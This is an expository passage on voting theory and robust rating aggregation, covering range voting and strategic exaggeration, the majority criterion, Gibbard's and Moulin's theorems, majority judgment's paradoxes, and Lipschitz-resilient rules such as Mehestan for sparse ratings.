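A range ballot with only top and bottom scores is an approval ballot in larger units. *Preference Intensity Representation* proves a more general result for rules that add up points. If two such rules have the same extremal ballots, apart from the size of the units, strategic voters produce the same equilibrium results under both in large elections. A ballot is extremal if it distinguishes between candidates and is not a mixture of other ballots. For example, the ballot 10, 6, 0 is not extremal, because it is a mixture of 60% of 10, 10, 0 and 40% of 10, 0, 0. Range voting and approval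 voting have the same extremal ballots apart from units, so range voting's finer scale makes no difference in large elections if every voter is strategic.

Rescaling each ballot to run from 0 to 1 doesn't prevent exaggeration, because a voter can still move the middle options to either end of the scale. Dhillon and Mertens expected voters under relative utilitarianism to do this.

The theorem fails in small groups, where one ballot can change which candidates are close. For example, our voter might be on a small committee and think two sets of totals from the other members are equally likely.

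| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Others' totals in the first case | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| Others' totals in the second case | 0 | 16 | 19 |

She gives A 10 and C 0. If she gives B 4, A wins the first case by 22 to 21, and B wins the second by 20 to 19. If she scored B any higher, A would no longer win the first case outright, and if she scored B any lower, B would no longer win the second outright. Her best score for B is therefore 4, which is neither extreme nor honest. Even so, finer scales may achieve little in small groups, where adding grades does not significantly change the set of possible winners, according to the abstract of *Overstating*.

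### Honest voters among exaggerators

Critics of range voting worry most about electorates in which some people exaggerate and others don't. Suppose everyone's honest scores for A and B are two points apart on a scale from 0 to 10. If A's supporters exaggerate by giving A 10 and B 0, while B's supporters score honestly, A wins with the support of just over a sixth of the voters, even though A's supporters feel no more strongly than B's.

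Other voting methods also reward strategy, but the critics argue that range voting makes the best strategy unusually obvious. Under many ranked methods, a voter has to think hard about when to misreport, and may not bother. Under range voting, a voter needs no special knowledge to see that a 10 helps a candidate more than a 7. The critics therefore object that range voting invites voters to report nuanced opinions but penalises those who do. They prefer approval voting, which makes everyone use the extremes, or the Borda count, which converts each voter's ranking into equally spaced scores.

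The critics accept that range voting can work if everyone wants the best result for the group, as members of a grant panel might, because exaggerating would then defeat the voters' own purpose. The objection is strongest where only one side exaggerates, since opposing extreme scores offset each other. How much it matters in practice depends on how voters use the scale.

### The majority criterion

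The majority criterion requires any candidate who is the favourite of more than half the voters to win. Range voting violates it. *The "Majority criterion" and Range Voting*, a page on a website that promotes range voting, gives an example with 100 voters and a scale from 0 to 99.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 voters, each | 99 | 50 | 0 |
| 49 voters, each | 0 | 99 | 10 |
| Total | 5,049 | 7,401 | 490 |
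| Total if the 51 give Y 0 | 5,049 | 4,851 | 490 |

Y wins by 7,401 to 5,049, though 51 voters prefer X to every other candidate. If those 51 voters gave Y a score of 0, X would win by 198 points.

The first defence of range voting is that a determined majority can always get its way. The Center for Election Science's *Score Voting, Approval Voting, and Majority Rule* says that its members need only "bullet vote", giving their favourite the top score and everyone else the bottom one. The Center suggests that if they don't, they must be nearly indifferent about the result.

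The arithmetic is correct, but X wins only if at least 48 of its 51 supporters exaggerate, because each one who lowers Y from 50 to 0 cuts Y's lead of 2,352 points by only 50. Y wins if four X supporters rate honestly, which they may do even if they care about the result, because they don't know how close the race is or think that they should answer truthfully.

Bullet voting is also risky for a group that wrongly believes it is a majority. Suppose X has only 40 supporters, with the same opinions as before. Another 45 voters give Z 99, Y 50 and X 0, and the last 15 give Y 99 and the others 0. With honest ballots, Y wins with 5,735 points to Z's 4,455 and X's 3,960. If X's supporters bullet vote, Y falls to 3,735 and Z wins, which is their worst result. The page with the example acknowledges this risk and presents it as a benefit because it encourages honest scores. But the risk also makes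 the majority's power least useful when the majority is unsure of its size.

The second defence is that overriding a majority can be right when its preference is weak. For example, three friends must share one pizza. Two prefer pepperoni but like mushroom almost as much, and the third is Jewish and can't eat pepperoni. Mushroom is plainly the better choice, although the majority prefers pepperoni.

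This example is convincing because everybody knows why the third friend objects. The election is less clear. Its majority has more than a mild preference for X, since it rates Y only about halfway between its best and worst candidates. If Y wins instead of X, the 51 lose 49 points each, or 2,499 in total, and the 49 gain 99 points each, or 4,851. Y is the better choice if the points measure everyone's utility in the same unit. But if the 49 really valued X at more than 48 and wrote 0 to help Y, X had the higher honest total and the rule elected the wrong candidate.

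The two defences also weaken each other. The pepperoni fans could have bullet voted and won by 198 to 99, leaving the third friend with nothing to eat. Range voting protects a minority with strong feelings only while the majority chooses not to use the power that the first defence describes. The same website claims that, under reasonable assumptions, strategic voters elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. This is the candidate who beats every other in a head-to-head majority vote, which is X in the example. The first defence therefore applies to strategic voters, who elect X, and the second to honest voters, who elect Y.

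### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Defenders of range voting can fairly reply that no rule is free from strategy. Gibbard (1973) proved a general version of this claim in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite independently published a proof for rankings in 1975. If a rule picks a single winner from voters' rankings without using chance, and at least three candidates can win, then either one voter is a dictator or a voter can sometimes get a better result by submitting a false ranking.

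One way to prove this is to use the voting rule to build a ranking for the group, then apply Arrow's theorem. The group ranks x above y if x wins when every voter moves both to the top of their ranking, keeping the two in the same order. If nobody can gain by misreporting, the results form a consistent ranking, and the comparison of x with y depends only on how people rank those two. Arrow's theorem then implies that somebody is a dictator.

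Gibbard's theorem also covers ballots that are not rankings, including scores and grades. It concerns dominant strategies, meaning ballots that are best for a voter whatever the others do. If a rule has three or more possible winners and does not use randomness, it can guarantee that every voter always has a dominant strategy only if it is dictatorial. The voter who valued B at 6 had no dominant strategy, because her best score for B depended on how the others voted.

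The theorem rules out a guarantee and nothing more. It doesn't tell us how often a voter can gain by misreporting, how much the voter needs to know about other ballots, or how much harm results. A rule that rarely rewards a lie and one that nearly always does both fail. The theorem therefore does not refute the critics' claim that range voting tempts voters more than other methods do. It also leaves several ways out. With two candidates, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. The rule may use chance, or people's preferences may follow a pattern that the theorem does not assume. (Payments change the problem as well, as in quadratic voting, where votes have a rising price.)

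### Rules that use scores and chance

A voting rule that uses chance could let a strong preference raise a candidate's probability of winning instead of deciding the election outright. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) proves a limit on such rules. If every voter always has a dominant strategy and uses it, the rule must be a lottery over unilateral rules, where only one voter can influence the outcome, and duple rules, where only two fixed options can win. The theorem covers any rule with finitely many options, voters and possible ballots, including range voting with whole-number scores.

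For example, an organiser could draw one voter at random and elect that person's favourite, or draw two candidates at random and hold a majority vote between them. A unilateral rule can use intensity, for instance by letting the chosen voter pick either B for certain or a coin toss between A and C. Our voter, who values B at 6, would choose B, while someone who valued B at 4 would choose the coin toss. But other voters' preferences don't affect the choice. Under a duple rule, several people can influence the result, but each does best by supporting their preferred option as strongly as possible, so intensity makes no difference. So by Gibbard's theorem, no strategyproof rule can weigh one person's strong preference against other people's mild ones.

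Aanund Hylland proved a stricter result in an unpublished paper, and *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives a simpler proof. Each voter reports a utility for each of at least three options, from 0 for the worst to 1 for a single best, and the rule may use these numbers in any way. Hylland added one condition, unanimity, which means that an option must win for certain if it is everyone's favourite. The coin toss above violates it, because C could win even if A were everyone's favourite. The only strategyproof rules that satisfy unanimity are random dictatorships, which give each voter a fixed probability of choosing the winner. They ignore everything in the reported utilities except each voter's favourite.

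In Brams's example, a random dictatorship that gives each voter an equal chance of deciding would elect A with a probability of 20%, however strongly voter 1 felt. No one gains influence by exaggerating, but a small group with an extreme favourite still has some chance of imposing it on everybody. The rule can also miss an excellent compromise. Dutta and colleagues describe 1,000 voters who all have different favourites but share a second choice, which can never win. If everyone valued that option at 0.9 and other people's favourites at almost nothing, it would give a total utility of 900, while the winner would give little more than 1.

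Hylland's theorem assumes that utilities can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. If voters notice only differences above some fixed size, strategyproof and unanimous rules other than random dictatorship exist. But Dutta and colleagues show that as this size shrinks towards zero, any convergent sequence of such rules approaches a random dictatorship. A coarse rating scale can therefore allow a somewhat better rule, but this advantage disappears as the scale becomes finer.

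### Averaging as a game

Preferences are often single-peaked when a group is choosing a number, such as a budget or a tax rate. This means that each person has one ideal number and likes a result less the further it is from that ideal in either direction. The two sides need not be symmetrical, so someone may mind overspending more than underspending. This simpler pattern makes exaggeration easier to analyse.

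*Assessing the Extent of Strategic Manipulation* (Renault and Trannoy, 2011) models voters who choose a result between 0 and 1 by averaging their votes and who know one another's ideal results. With n equally weighted voters, each can raise the average by at most 1/n. A voter votes 1 if her ideal is above every average she can reach, and 0 if it is below every average she can reach. Otherwise, she votes the number that makes the average equal her ideal.

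Suppose five people have ideals of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. If all vote honestly, the average is 0.38. The three lowest voters want less, so they switch to 0, and the average falls to 0.26. The other two now want more, so they switch to 1, and the average rises to 0.4. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody can get a result they prefer by changing only their own vote. The fourth voter has her ideal, the fifth cannot vote above 1, and the first three cannot vote below 0.

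Renault and Trannoy give a formula for the equilibrium result, which is always unique. It is the median of the n ideals and the fixed points 1/n, 2/n, …, (n − 1)/n. Here the fixed points are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the nine numbers in order are

0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, **0.4**, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9.

The fixed points are the averages that result when one, two, three or four of the five people vote 1 and the rest vote 0.

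If the highest ideal were 0.5 instead of 0.9, the honest average would fall to 0.3, but the equilibrium would still be 0.4. Once everyone exaggerates, a voter with an extreme ideal moves the average no more than a moderate voter does. This depends on the scale having an upper limit. If jurors can name any sum in damages from zero up, the one who wants the most gets the award she wants in equilibrium. For example, if two jurors want £100 and £10,000, they vote £0 and £20,000, which average £10,000.

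For a large group with equal weights, the equilibrium y is the number such that a share y of people have ideals above y. This limits how far exaggeration can move the result from the average ideal m. Since a share y of people have ideals of at least y, m is at least y². m is highest when those people all have an ideal of 1 and everyone else has an ideal just below y, so m is at most 2y − y². If the average ideal is 0.5, the equilibrium must lie between 0.29 and 0.71, whereas the median could be anywhere from 0 to 1. When 51% want 1 and 49% want 0, the median is 1, while averaging gives 0.51.

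The bias can still be large in other cases. If the average ideal is low, people who want less can reduce their votes only a little, while people in the middle can raise theirs a long way. Renault and Trannoy give an example in which 60% of ideals are spread evenly between 0 and 0.4, and the other 40% are exactly 0.4. The average ideal is 0.28, the median is 0.33 and the equilibrium under averaging is 0.4, so the median is closer to the average ideal.

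They also point to a French training tax that firms may divide among schools and training programmes, so the overall split is a weighted average of the firms' choices. Firms, especially small ones, typically give everything to one institution. This fits the prediction of extreme votes, although small firms may just want to avoid extra paperwork.

### Moulin's theorem

An organiser could instead ask for people's ideals and calculate the median of those and the fixed points directly. The result would be the same as in the equilibrium, but nobody would need to exaggerate or guess what others will do. *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness* (Moulin, 1980) describes all the rules with this advantage when n people with single-peaked preferences each report an ideal number. A rule is strategyproof, is efficient and treats everyone alike exactly when it takes the median of the n reports and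 n − 1 fixed extra votes, now known as phantom votes. A rule is efficient if no other result would be better for someone and worse for nobody.

The organiser chooses the phantom votes before seeing the reports, and different choices give very different rules. For the five ideals above:

| Phantom votes | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | The lowest ideal | 0.1 |
| 0, 0, 1, 1 | The ordinary median | 0.3 |
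| 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 | The equilibrium of averaging | 0.4 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | The highest ideal | 0.9 |

Jennings, Laraki and colleagues (2021) explain in *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* that without the efficiency condition, there are n + 1 phantom votes instead of n − 1. They also prove that evenly spaced phantoms give the only strategyproof rule that is proportional. If three of five people want 1 and two want 0, this rule gives 0.6, as the mean would, while the ordinary median gives 1. An organiser who likes averaging because it compromises between opposing camps can therefore use this rule to get the same kind of compromise without rewarding exaggeration.

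This holds because a median depends on which side of the result a report falls, but not on how far away it is. With the evenly spaced phantoms, the result is 0.4. If the person with an ideal of 0.9 reported 1, the result would not change, and reporting a number below 0.4 could only lower it. Similarly, those who want less than 0.4 can only push the result up. The fourth person already has her ideal.

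This reasoning fails if preferences are not single-peaked. Suppose the number is a school budget and the fifth person most wants 0.9, but would pay for a private school if the budget were too low for a good state school. Both 0.3 and 0.4 are too low, so she prefers 0.3, which costs her less in tax. By reporting 0 instead of 0.9, she lowers the result from 0.4 to 0.3.

Electing the candidate with the highest median grade creates the same difficulty, even though each grade lies on an ordered scale. A voter who thinks B deserves a 7 but prefers A wants B's median to be low enough for A to win, even if that is below 7. In the example below, five voters grade two candidates from 0 to 10.

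| | Grades from the other four voters | Her honest grade | Median | Median if she gives B 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 5, 6, 8 | 9 | 6 | 6 |
| B | 3, 5, 8, 9 | 7 | 7 | 5 |

With honest grades, B wins by 7 to 6. If she gives B 0, A wins by 6 to 5, which she prefers. By Moulin's theorem, no voter could gain from a dishonest grade if the group were only choosing a grade for B and everyone wanted that grade as close as possible to their own. Once the grades decide between candidates, she cares about who wins, and with three or more possible winners Gibbard's 1973 theorem applies as it does to range voting. The median does limit what she gains from an extreme grade, because a 5 for B would have lowered B's median as far as a 0.

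## Rules that limit what one rater can do

An organiser who cannot stop people from exaggerating can still choose a rule that limits how far one person can move the result. Suppose ten people rate a film on a scale with no upper end. Nine give it 3 and one gives it 100. The mean is 12.7, which is far from all ten ratings. The median is 3, and so is the mean of the eight ratings left after removing the highest and the lowest.

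### Breakdown points

A rule's breakdown point is the smallest share of false inputs that can push its output arbitrarily far. In the table, x₍₁₎ is the lowest of n ratings and x₍ₙ₎ is the highest.

| Rule | Formula | Result for the film | False ratings needed, out of n | Out of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | (x₍₁₎ + … + x₍ₙ₎) / n | 12.7 | 1 | 1 |
| Trimmed mean | Average of x₍ₖ₊₁₎ to x₍ₙ₋ₖ₎ | 3, with k = 1 | k + 1 | 2, with k = 1 |
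| Median | Middle rating, or midpoint of the middle two | 3 | About half | 5 |

The trimmed mean drops the k lowest and the k highest ratings and averages the rest. With k = 1, two ratings of 100 are enough to distort it. If eight people say 3 and two say 100, one 100 remains after trimming and the result is 15.1, while the median is still 3. Dropping two ratings from each end brings the trimmed mean back to 3. Dropping more ratings brings the rule closer to the median, so the organiser can choose any breakdown point up to a half. However, fewer ratings then count, and the dropped ones may have been informative, as the lowest guesses were for Galton's ox.

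The mean breaks so easily because it minimises the total squared distance to the ratings, and squaring gives distant ratings more influence. The single 100 raises the mean until the 100 is 87.3 points above it, which balances the nine other ratings, each 9.7 points below. The median minimises the total unsquared distance, so a rating's influence does not grow with its distance, and the median stays at 3 whatever the tenth rating is. Nienkötter, Vega-Pons and Jiang (2025) prove in *Robustness of Generalized Median Computation for Consensus Learning in Arbitrary Spaces* that for any kind of object, the one with the smallest total distance to the others has a breakdown point of at least a half, as long as a detour is never shorter than the direct route. This covers rankings, for example, if the distance between two rankings is the number of pairs they put in a different order.

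One rater can still have a large effect under a rule with a high breakdown point, such as the median. Nienkötter and colleagues also show that replacing k of n ratings moves the median by at most 4/(n − 2k) times the total distance of the remaining ratings from their own median. This limit is small when people broadly agree. If nine people say 3, the total is zero, so a tenth can't move the median at all. The limit is much larger when people split into two distant groups. If four people say 0 and four say 10, the total is 40, and the limit for a ninth rater is 22.9, which is wider than the whole scale. The ninth rater can set the median anywhere from 0 to 10, but can only move the mean between 4.4 and 5.6.

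Trimming also leaves raters some reason to exaggerate. If four panel members report 2, 4, 5 and 8 and the fifth thinks 6, the trimmed mean is 5 when the fifth reports honestly. By reporting 8, the fifth member raises it to 5.7, which is closer to 6. Reporting more than 8 doesn't raise it any further. The median is 5 either way, as Moulin's theorem implies.

### Majority judgment

The median's resistance to extreme ratings is a reason to use it in elections. Balinski and Laraki (2007) proposed such a method, majority judgment, in *A theory of measuring, electing, and ranking*. Voters grade every candidate in words such as "excellent", "good" or "to be rejected", and the candidate with the highest median grade wins. If the number of voters is even, the median is the lower of the two middle grades. In *Majority Judgment*, Balinski and Laraki claim that the method resists manipulation, encourages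 honesty and avoids the paradoxes of Condorcet and Arrow.

One argument for using the median is Galton's, that a majority would reject any other figure. The median also removes many voters' reasons to exaggerate. Suppose Gore's median is 6 and Bush's is 5 on a scale from 0 to 9. A voter who honestly gives Gore 8 and Bush 4 can't raise Gore's median or lower Bush's by writing 9 and 0 instead, whereas under range voting that change would add five points to Gore's margin over Bush.

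Majority judgment also agrees with majority rule when two candidates polarise the voters, meaning that the higher a voter grades A, the lower that voter grades B. If an odd number of such voters are ordered from the lowest grade for A to the highest, the middle voter's grades are the medians for both candidates. If that voter prefers A, so does every voter later in the order, and together they form a majority. In Brams's election, B wins by a median of 2 to 1, and voter 1's five-point gap has no effect.

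### When the higher median defies nearly everyone

Not all elections are polarised in this way. Here five voters grade two candidates from 0 to 6.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 | Voter 5 | Median | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 14 |
| B | 2 | 5 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 17 |

A wins under majority judgment, though four of the five voters prefer B and B has the higher total. A has the higher median because a majority gives A at least 3, while only a minority gives B at least 3. Voters 2 and 3 give both candidates at least 3, and voters 4 and 5 give both less than 3, so voter 1 decides the result by giving A at least 3 and B less than 3.

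Laslier (2018), in *The strange "Majority Judgment"*, describes 101 voters who give marks out of 20. Fifty give A 20 and B 11, fifty give A 9 and B 0, and one gives A 9 and B 10. B wins by a median of 10 to 9. This result can't be defended as protecting a minority with strong feelings, because 100 voters prefer A by nine points and only one prefers B, by a single point. The median reduces the power of extreme raters, but in this election it lets a voter with a mild preference decide the result because that voter's grades happen to be the two medians.

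Defenders may object that such ballots are contrived. *On Balinski & Laraki's "majority judgment" median-based range-like voting scheme*, a critique on a website that promotes range voting, uses an invented election loosely modelled on the 2000 American presidential race to address this objection. Laslier gives a version with marks out of 20.

| | 49% of voters | 3% of voters | 48% of voters | Median | Mean |
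|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gore | 20 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 10.9 |
| Nader | 6 | 20 | 0 | 6 | 3.5 |
| Bush | 0 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 9.6 |

Nader wins, though 97% of voters prefer Gore to him. If Gore's supporters had given Nader 3 instead of 6, Gore would have won 4 to 3. These voters are more plausible than the 101 above, but they are still invented, so the example shows only that the failure can happen without strange opinions.

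Laslier explains the failures by connecting majority judgment with maximin, which judges an option by its worst-off person. Majority judgment applies maximin to the half of the voters who are easiest to satisfy and ignores the rest. Suppose voters and candidates sit on a line from 0 on the left to 1 on the right, and everyone gives higher grades to closer candidates. If 49% of voters are spread evenly over the left half and 51% over the right half, a candidate at 0.51 beats every other in a head-to-head vote. Majority judgment instead picks a candidate at about 0.75, the middle of the right-hand camp, because half the voters are within 0.25 of that point. It would have picked the centre if the camps were exactly equal, so moving one voter in a hundred from left to right shifts the winner by a quarter of the spectrum.

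### Extra voters, districts and ties

Majority judgment can also give people a result they like less if they vote than if they stay away. In an example that Laslier adapts from Manzoor Zahid, nine friends grade two restaurants on a scale written here as 0 ("to be rejected") to 6 ("excellent").

| | Grades from nine friends | Median | Median after two more friends arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6, 5, 5, 3, 3, 3, 2, 2, 2 | 3 | 3 |
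| B | 5, 5, 4, 4, 2, 2, 1, 0, 0 | 2 | 4 |

Restaurant A leads restaurant B with a median grade of 3 to B's 2. Two more voters then each give A a 6 and B a 5. Their votes make B the winner, although both of them prefer A. All their grades are above the old medians, so each median moves up one place in its sorted list of grades. The next grade in A's list is another 3, but the next in B's is a 4. Under range voting this cannot happen if everyone scores both restaurants, because a voter who scores A higher always adds to A's lead.

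A similar problem appears when an organiser combines districts. In an example on the range-voting site, A has the higher median in each of two districts (7 to 6 and 3 to 2), but B has the higher median when the districts are combined (5 to 4).

With only a few grades, candidates often share the same median, so the tie-break matters. Majority judgment removes one median grade from each tied candidate and compares the medians again, repeating this until one candidate is ahead. MacIver gives an example with five voters and a scale from 0 to 4 in *Small elections comparing Majority Judgement, Range Voting and Condorcet winners*.

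| | Scores | Total | Median | Median after removing one 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First candidate | 1, 2, 3, 3, 4 | 13 | 3 | 2 |
| Second candidate | 2, 0, 4, 4, 0 | 10 | 2 | – |
| Third candidate | 0, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 12 | 3 | 3 |

The first candidate has the highest total, the second beats each of the others head-to-head, and the third wins the tie-break, so three reasonable rules produce three different winners.

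The tie-break decides the election when every candidate gets the lowest grade from more than half the voters. All the medians are then at the bottom, and the candidate with the fewest lowest grades wins. A candidate with 40% Ds and 60% Fs beats one with 30% As and 70% Fs, because the tie-break treats an A and a D the same.

### Whether voters would still exaggerate

The last defence of the method is that it might encourage more honest ballots, which could outweigh its odd results on such ballots. But some voters can still gain by lowering a rival's grade, as the voter who cut B from 7 to 0 did. The critics estimate that about half the voters in a close two-way race can gain this way. They add that few voters can know beforehand whether they are in that half, and since exaggerating never hurts a voter in such a race, it is the safe choice.

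Laslier reaches a similar conclusion about ties. If A and B share a median of "fair", the tie-break depends on how many voters rate each of them above or below "fair". Everyone who prefers A should therefore rate A above "fair" and B below it, which is the same advice as under range voting.

The critics also compare how far one-sided exaggeration distorts the scores. In their model, honest scores for two candidates are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and only Bush's supporters exaggerate. If all of them do, the means become 0.67 for Bush and 0.33 for Gore, while the medians become 1 and 0. When fewer than about 46% of them exaggerate, the two rules do almost equally well, with the median slightly ahead. *On Balinski & Laraki's "majority judgment"* concedes that this model is a special case. In a more general version, the median is exactly twice as resistant to exaggeration as the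 mean in every other case. The theory therefore gives Balinski and Laraki some support, but it falls far short of guaranteeing honest scores.

Bucklin voting works like majority judgment with ranks in place of grades. It counts first choices, then adds second choices, and so on until a candidate has support from half the voters. Several American states and cities adopted versions of it between 1910 and 1930 and later dropped it. Many voters named only one candidate, which avoided helping a rival. Laslier thinks this may have been strategic but allows that it may have been habit.

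### Choosing one number

These failures come from comparing the medians of several candidates. The median avoids them when a group chooses a single number and preferences are single-peaked. Lederer (2025) notes in *Robust Voting Rules on the Interval Domain* that nobody can then gain by not voting, and that two groups that would choose the same option separately also choose it together.

Moulin's argument for the median in this setting is about honesty. Nakada and Yoshimura (2026), in *Peak-Robust Voting Rules*, arrive at the same rule without mentioning strategy. They suppose that an odd number of people each have an ideal point on an ordered list of options, and that a rule may pick one option or several. They impose three conditions:

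- The rule never picks an option if everybody prefers some other one.
- If the rule picks one option and leaves out another, no majority could prefer the one left out, whatever people's preferences are away from their ideals (peak-robustness).
- Changing the lowest and highest ideals makes no difference if the ideals between them stay the same (tail invariance).

Only the median meets all three conditions. A majority prefers the median ideal to any other option, so peak-robustness requires the rule to pick it. If the rule also picked a second option, say a higher one, the organiser would have to allow that a majority might prefer some still lower option to it. Repeating this argument in both directions shows that the rule has to pick every option on the list. By the first condition, it can do that only when somebody's ideal lies at each end of the list. But then moving those two extreme ideals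 inwards would change the result, which tail invariance forbids.

The trimmed mean protects against outliers but can fail the majority condition. With ideals of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.9, dropping the extremes and averaging gives 0.4, which doesn't depend on the two extreme values, but three of the five people prefer 0.2 to 0.4. The theorem is therefore no reason for an organiser who wants protection from outliers, but doesn't insist on majority rule, to give up the trimmed mean. Nakada and Yoshimura also weaken peak-robustness and add conditions on how the result responds to changes in people's ideals. This allows rules that return a range, such as everything from the second-lowest ideal to the second-highest.

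### When few people rate an item

So far everyone has rated everything, but on a website with millions of items most people rate almost none of them. The breakdown point of a half then applies only to the few people who rated a particular item. If a malicious rater is the only one to rate a video and gives it 100, both the mean and the median are 100, even if there are a million honest raters elsewhere on the site. This is a risk for platforms such as Tournesol, where volunteers judge online videos.

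*Robust Sparse Voting* proposes a different guarantee, Lipschitz resilience. A rule has this property if adding or removing one rater changes each option's score by at most a fixed amount L, regardless of the number or values of the other ratings. F malicious raters can therefore move a score by at most F × L.

The mean fails this test because one rater can move it to any value. The median also fails, even with many raters. Suppose 500 people rate an item 0 and 500 rate it 10, and the rule picks the middle value closer to zero when there are two. One more rating of 10 moves the median from 0 to 10. A wider gap between the two groups' ratings would make the jump larger, so no fixed L can bound it.

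The quadratically regularized median repairs this with an extra term. For ratings θ, it is the number z that minimises

z²/(2L) + Σ|z − θ|.

On its own, the sum on the right would give the ordinary median. The term on the left pulls z towards zero with a force of z/L, while each rater pulls on z with a force of at most 1. Adding or removing a rater changes the balance of forces by at most 1, so z moves by at most L.

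For the film with nine ratings of 3 and one of 100, L = 1 gives a result of 3. With L = 0.1 the result is 1.0, because all ten raters pull upwards with a combined force of 10 and the extra term matches it when z/0.1 = 10. Without the rating of 100 the result would be 0.9, so the extreme rater moves it by 0.1, which is exactly L. For the video with a single malicious rating of 100, the rule gives 1 with L = 1 and 0.1 with L = 0.1, instead of 100.

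Limiting each rater's influence also keeps the scores of items with few ratings close to zero. With L = 0.1, ten people who all think a film deserves 3 produce a score of only 1.0, and it takes 30 of them to reach 3. A good film that few people have seen therefore looks worse than an equally good one that many have seen. A site could measure ratings from a more suitable starting point than zero, such as the middle of its scale, but new items would still need many ratings to move away from it.

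The Lipschitz-robustified mean is for cases where the organiser wants the ordinary mean once enough people have taken part. With n raters, it works in three steps:

1. Find a centre, which is the quadratically regularized median with L/4 in place of L.
2. Move any rating more than Ln/4 from the centre to that distance.
3. Average the results.

For the film with L = 1, the centre is 2.5 and the permitted distance is also 2.5, so the rating of 100 counts as 5. The nine 3s are unchanged, and the mean is (27 + 5)/10 = 3.2. With L = 0.1, every rating counts as 0.5, so the mean is 0.5.

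The permitted distance grows with the number of raters, so honest extreme ratings eventually count in full. If all ratings are between −Δ and Δ, the rule gives exactly the ordinary mean once there are at least 8Δ/L raters, and Δ doesn't have to be known in advance. The drawback is that if one rater in ten still gives 100 as the audience grows, those ratings also eventually count in full, even if they are dishonest.

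| Raters | Mean | Median | Regularized median, L = 1 | Robustified mean, L = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.7 | 3 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 12.7 | 3 | 3 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.7 | 3 | 3 | 12.7 |

The robustified mean limits how far each rater can move the result, but a hundred raters acting together can move it a hundred times as far. The limit therefore gives very little protection if one person can open a hundred accounts.

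### Mehestan

Sparse ratings cause another problem when people use the scale differently. Suppose everyone agrees that six films deserve 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 11 points. Half the raters have seen films 1 to 4, and the other half have seen films 2, 3, 5 and 6. An organiser who rescales each person's scores to run from 0 to 1 gets this:

| Film | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed merit | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 11 |
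| First group, rescaled | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1 | – | – |
| Second group, rescaled | – | 0 | 0.2 | – | 0.6 | 1 |
| After a common scale and shift | −0.075 | 0.075 | 0.375 | 0.675 | 0.975 | 1.575 |

Film 4 gets 1 and film 5 gets 0.6, although everybody who knew both would prefer film 5. Film 4 was merely the best that the first group had seen. *Robust Sparse Voting* proves that no reasonable rule can avoid such errors if it rescales each rater without looking at the others. Its own algorithm, Mehestan, uses the films that raters have in common. It has four steps:

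1. Rescale each rater's scores to run from 0 to 1.
2. Find a common scale. For each pair of raters, compare the gaps they leave between items that both have scored. The first group's gap between films 2 and 3 is 0.4 and the second group's is 0.2, so the second group in effect votes to multiply the first group's scores by 0.5. The first group votes to leave them alone, and the average is 0.75. By the same calculation, the second group's scores are due for a multiplier of 1.5.
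3. Find a common shift. The first group's scores for films 2 and 3 are now 0.15 higher than the second group's. Averaging the votes again lowers the first group by 0.075 and raises the second by 0.075.
4. Combine the adjusted scores for each film.

In the last row of the table, the two groups agree about films 2 and 3, and the gaps between all six films are in the right proportion. This result assumes enough raters for the robust rules to behave like an ordinary mean and median. Mehestan uses the robustified mean in steps 2 and 3, so that a malicious rater can't distort everyone else's scale, and the regularized median in step 4. Because errors in one step carry into the next, Mehestan gives each step a limit of L/7, which keeps the total effect of one rater on any film within L.

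The main theorem says when Mehestan recovers preferences that everybody shares. Each rater's scores must be the shared scores multiplied by some positive number and shifted by another. Every two raters must have at least two items in common that each of them scored differently. Finally, the number of raters for every item must be at least

N₀ = (8/L) × (largest gap between items / smallest nonzero gap)².

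For the six films, the largest gap is 11 and the smallest is 1, so the theorem requires 968 raters per film with L = 1 and 9,680 with L = 0.1. Halving each rater's influence doubles the number required. Nobody has shown whether this trade-off applies to every resilient rule or only to Mehestan. The guarantee also covers only unanimous preferences. *Robust Sparse Voting* conjectures that no rule with Lipschitz resilience can be guaranteed to recover preferences that only a majority shares.

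The same paper tests the algorithm on artificial data with 150 voters and 300 items. The items' true scores come from a bell curve, and each honest voter reports them on a randomly stretched and shifted scale. Most scores are missing in the sparser runs, and they are not missing at random, because half the voters never score the best fifth of the items and the other half never score the worst fifth. The researchers measured the correlation between each method's results and the true scores, averaged over 20 runs.

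Taking the median of the raw scores failed to recover the true scores. Rescaling each voter's scores separately before taking the median also failed, even with more scores. Mehestan recovered the true scores once voters had scored enough items. With very few scores, though, it did worse than separate rescaling, because too few voters had scored the same items to establish a shared scale.

In another test, honest voters scored about 8% of the items, and malicious voters all submitted the same random score for each of the 300 items. Mehestan with L = 0.1 performed better than Mehestan with no limit, which did poorly because the attackers distorted the common scale. Without attackers, the limit of 0.1 reduced accuracy only slightly.

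The theorem doesn't fully explain these good results. Among 300 scores from a bell curve, at least two are almost identical, so N₀, the number of raters the theorem requires, would typically exceed the world's population. The theorem therefore gives a cautious guarantee, not a practical estimate of how many raters a site needs. However, the test was easy for the algorithm, because all honest voters agreed perfectly apart from their use of the scale, and the attackers sent random scores instead of targeting particular items or the common scale.

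### A minority with much at stake

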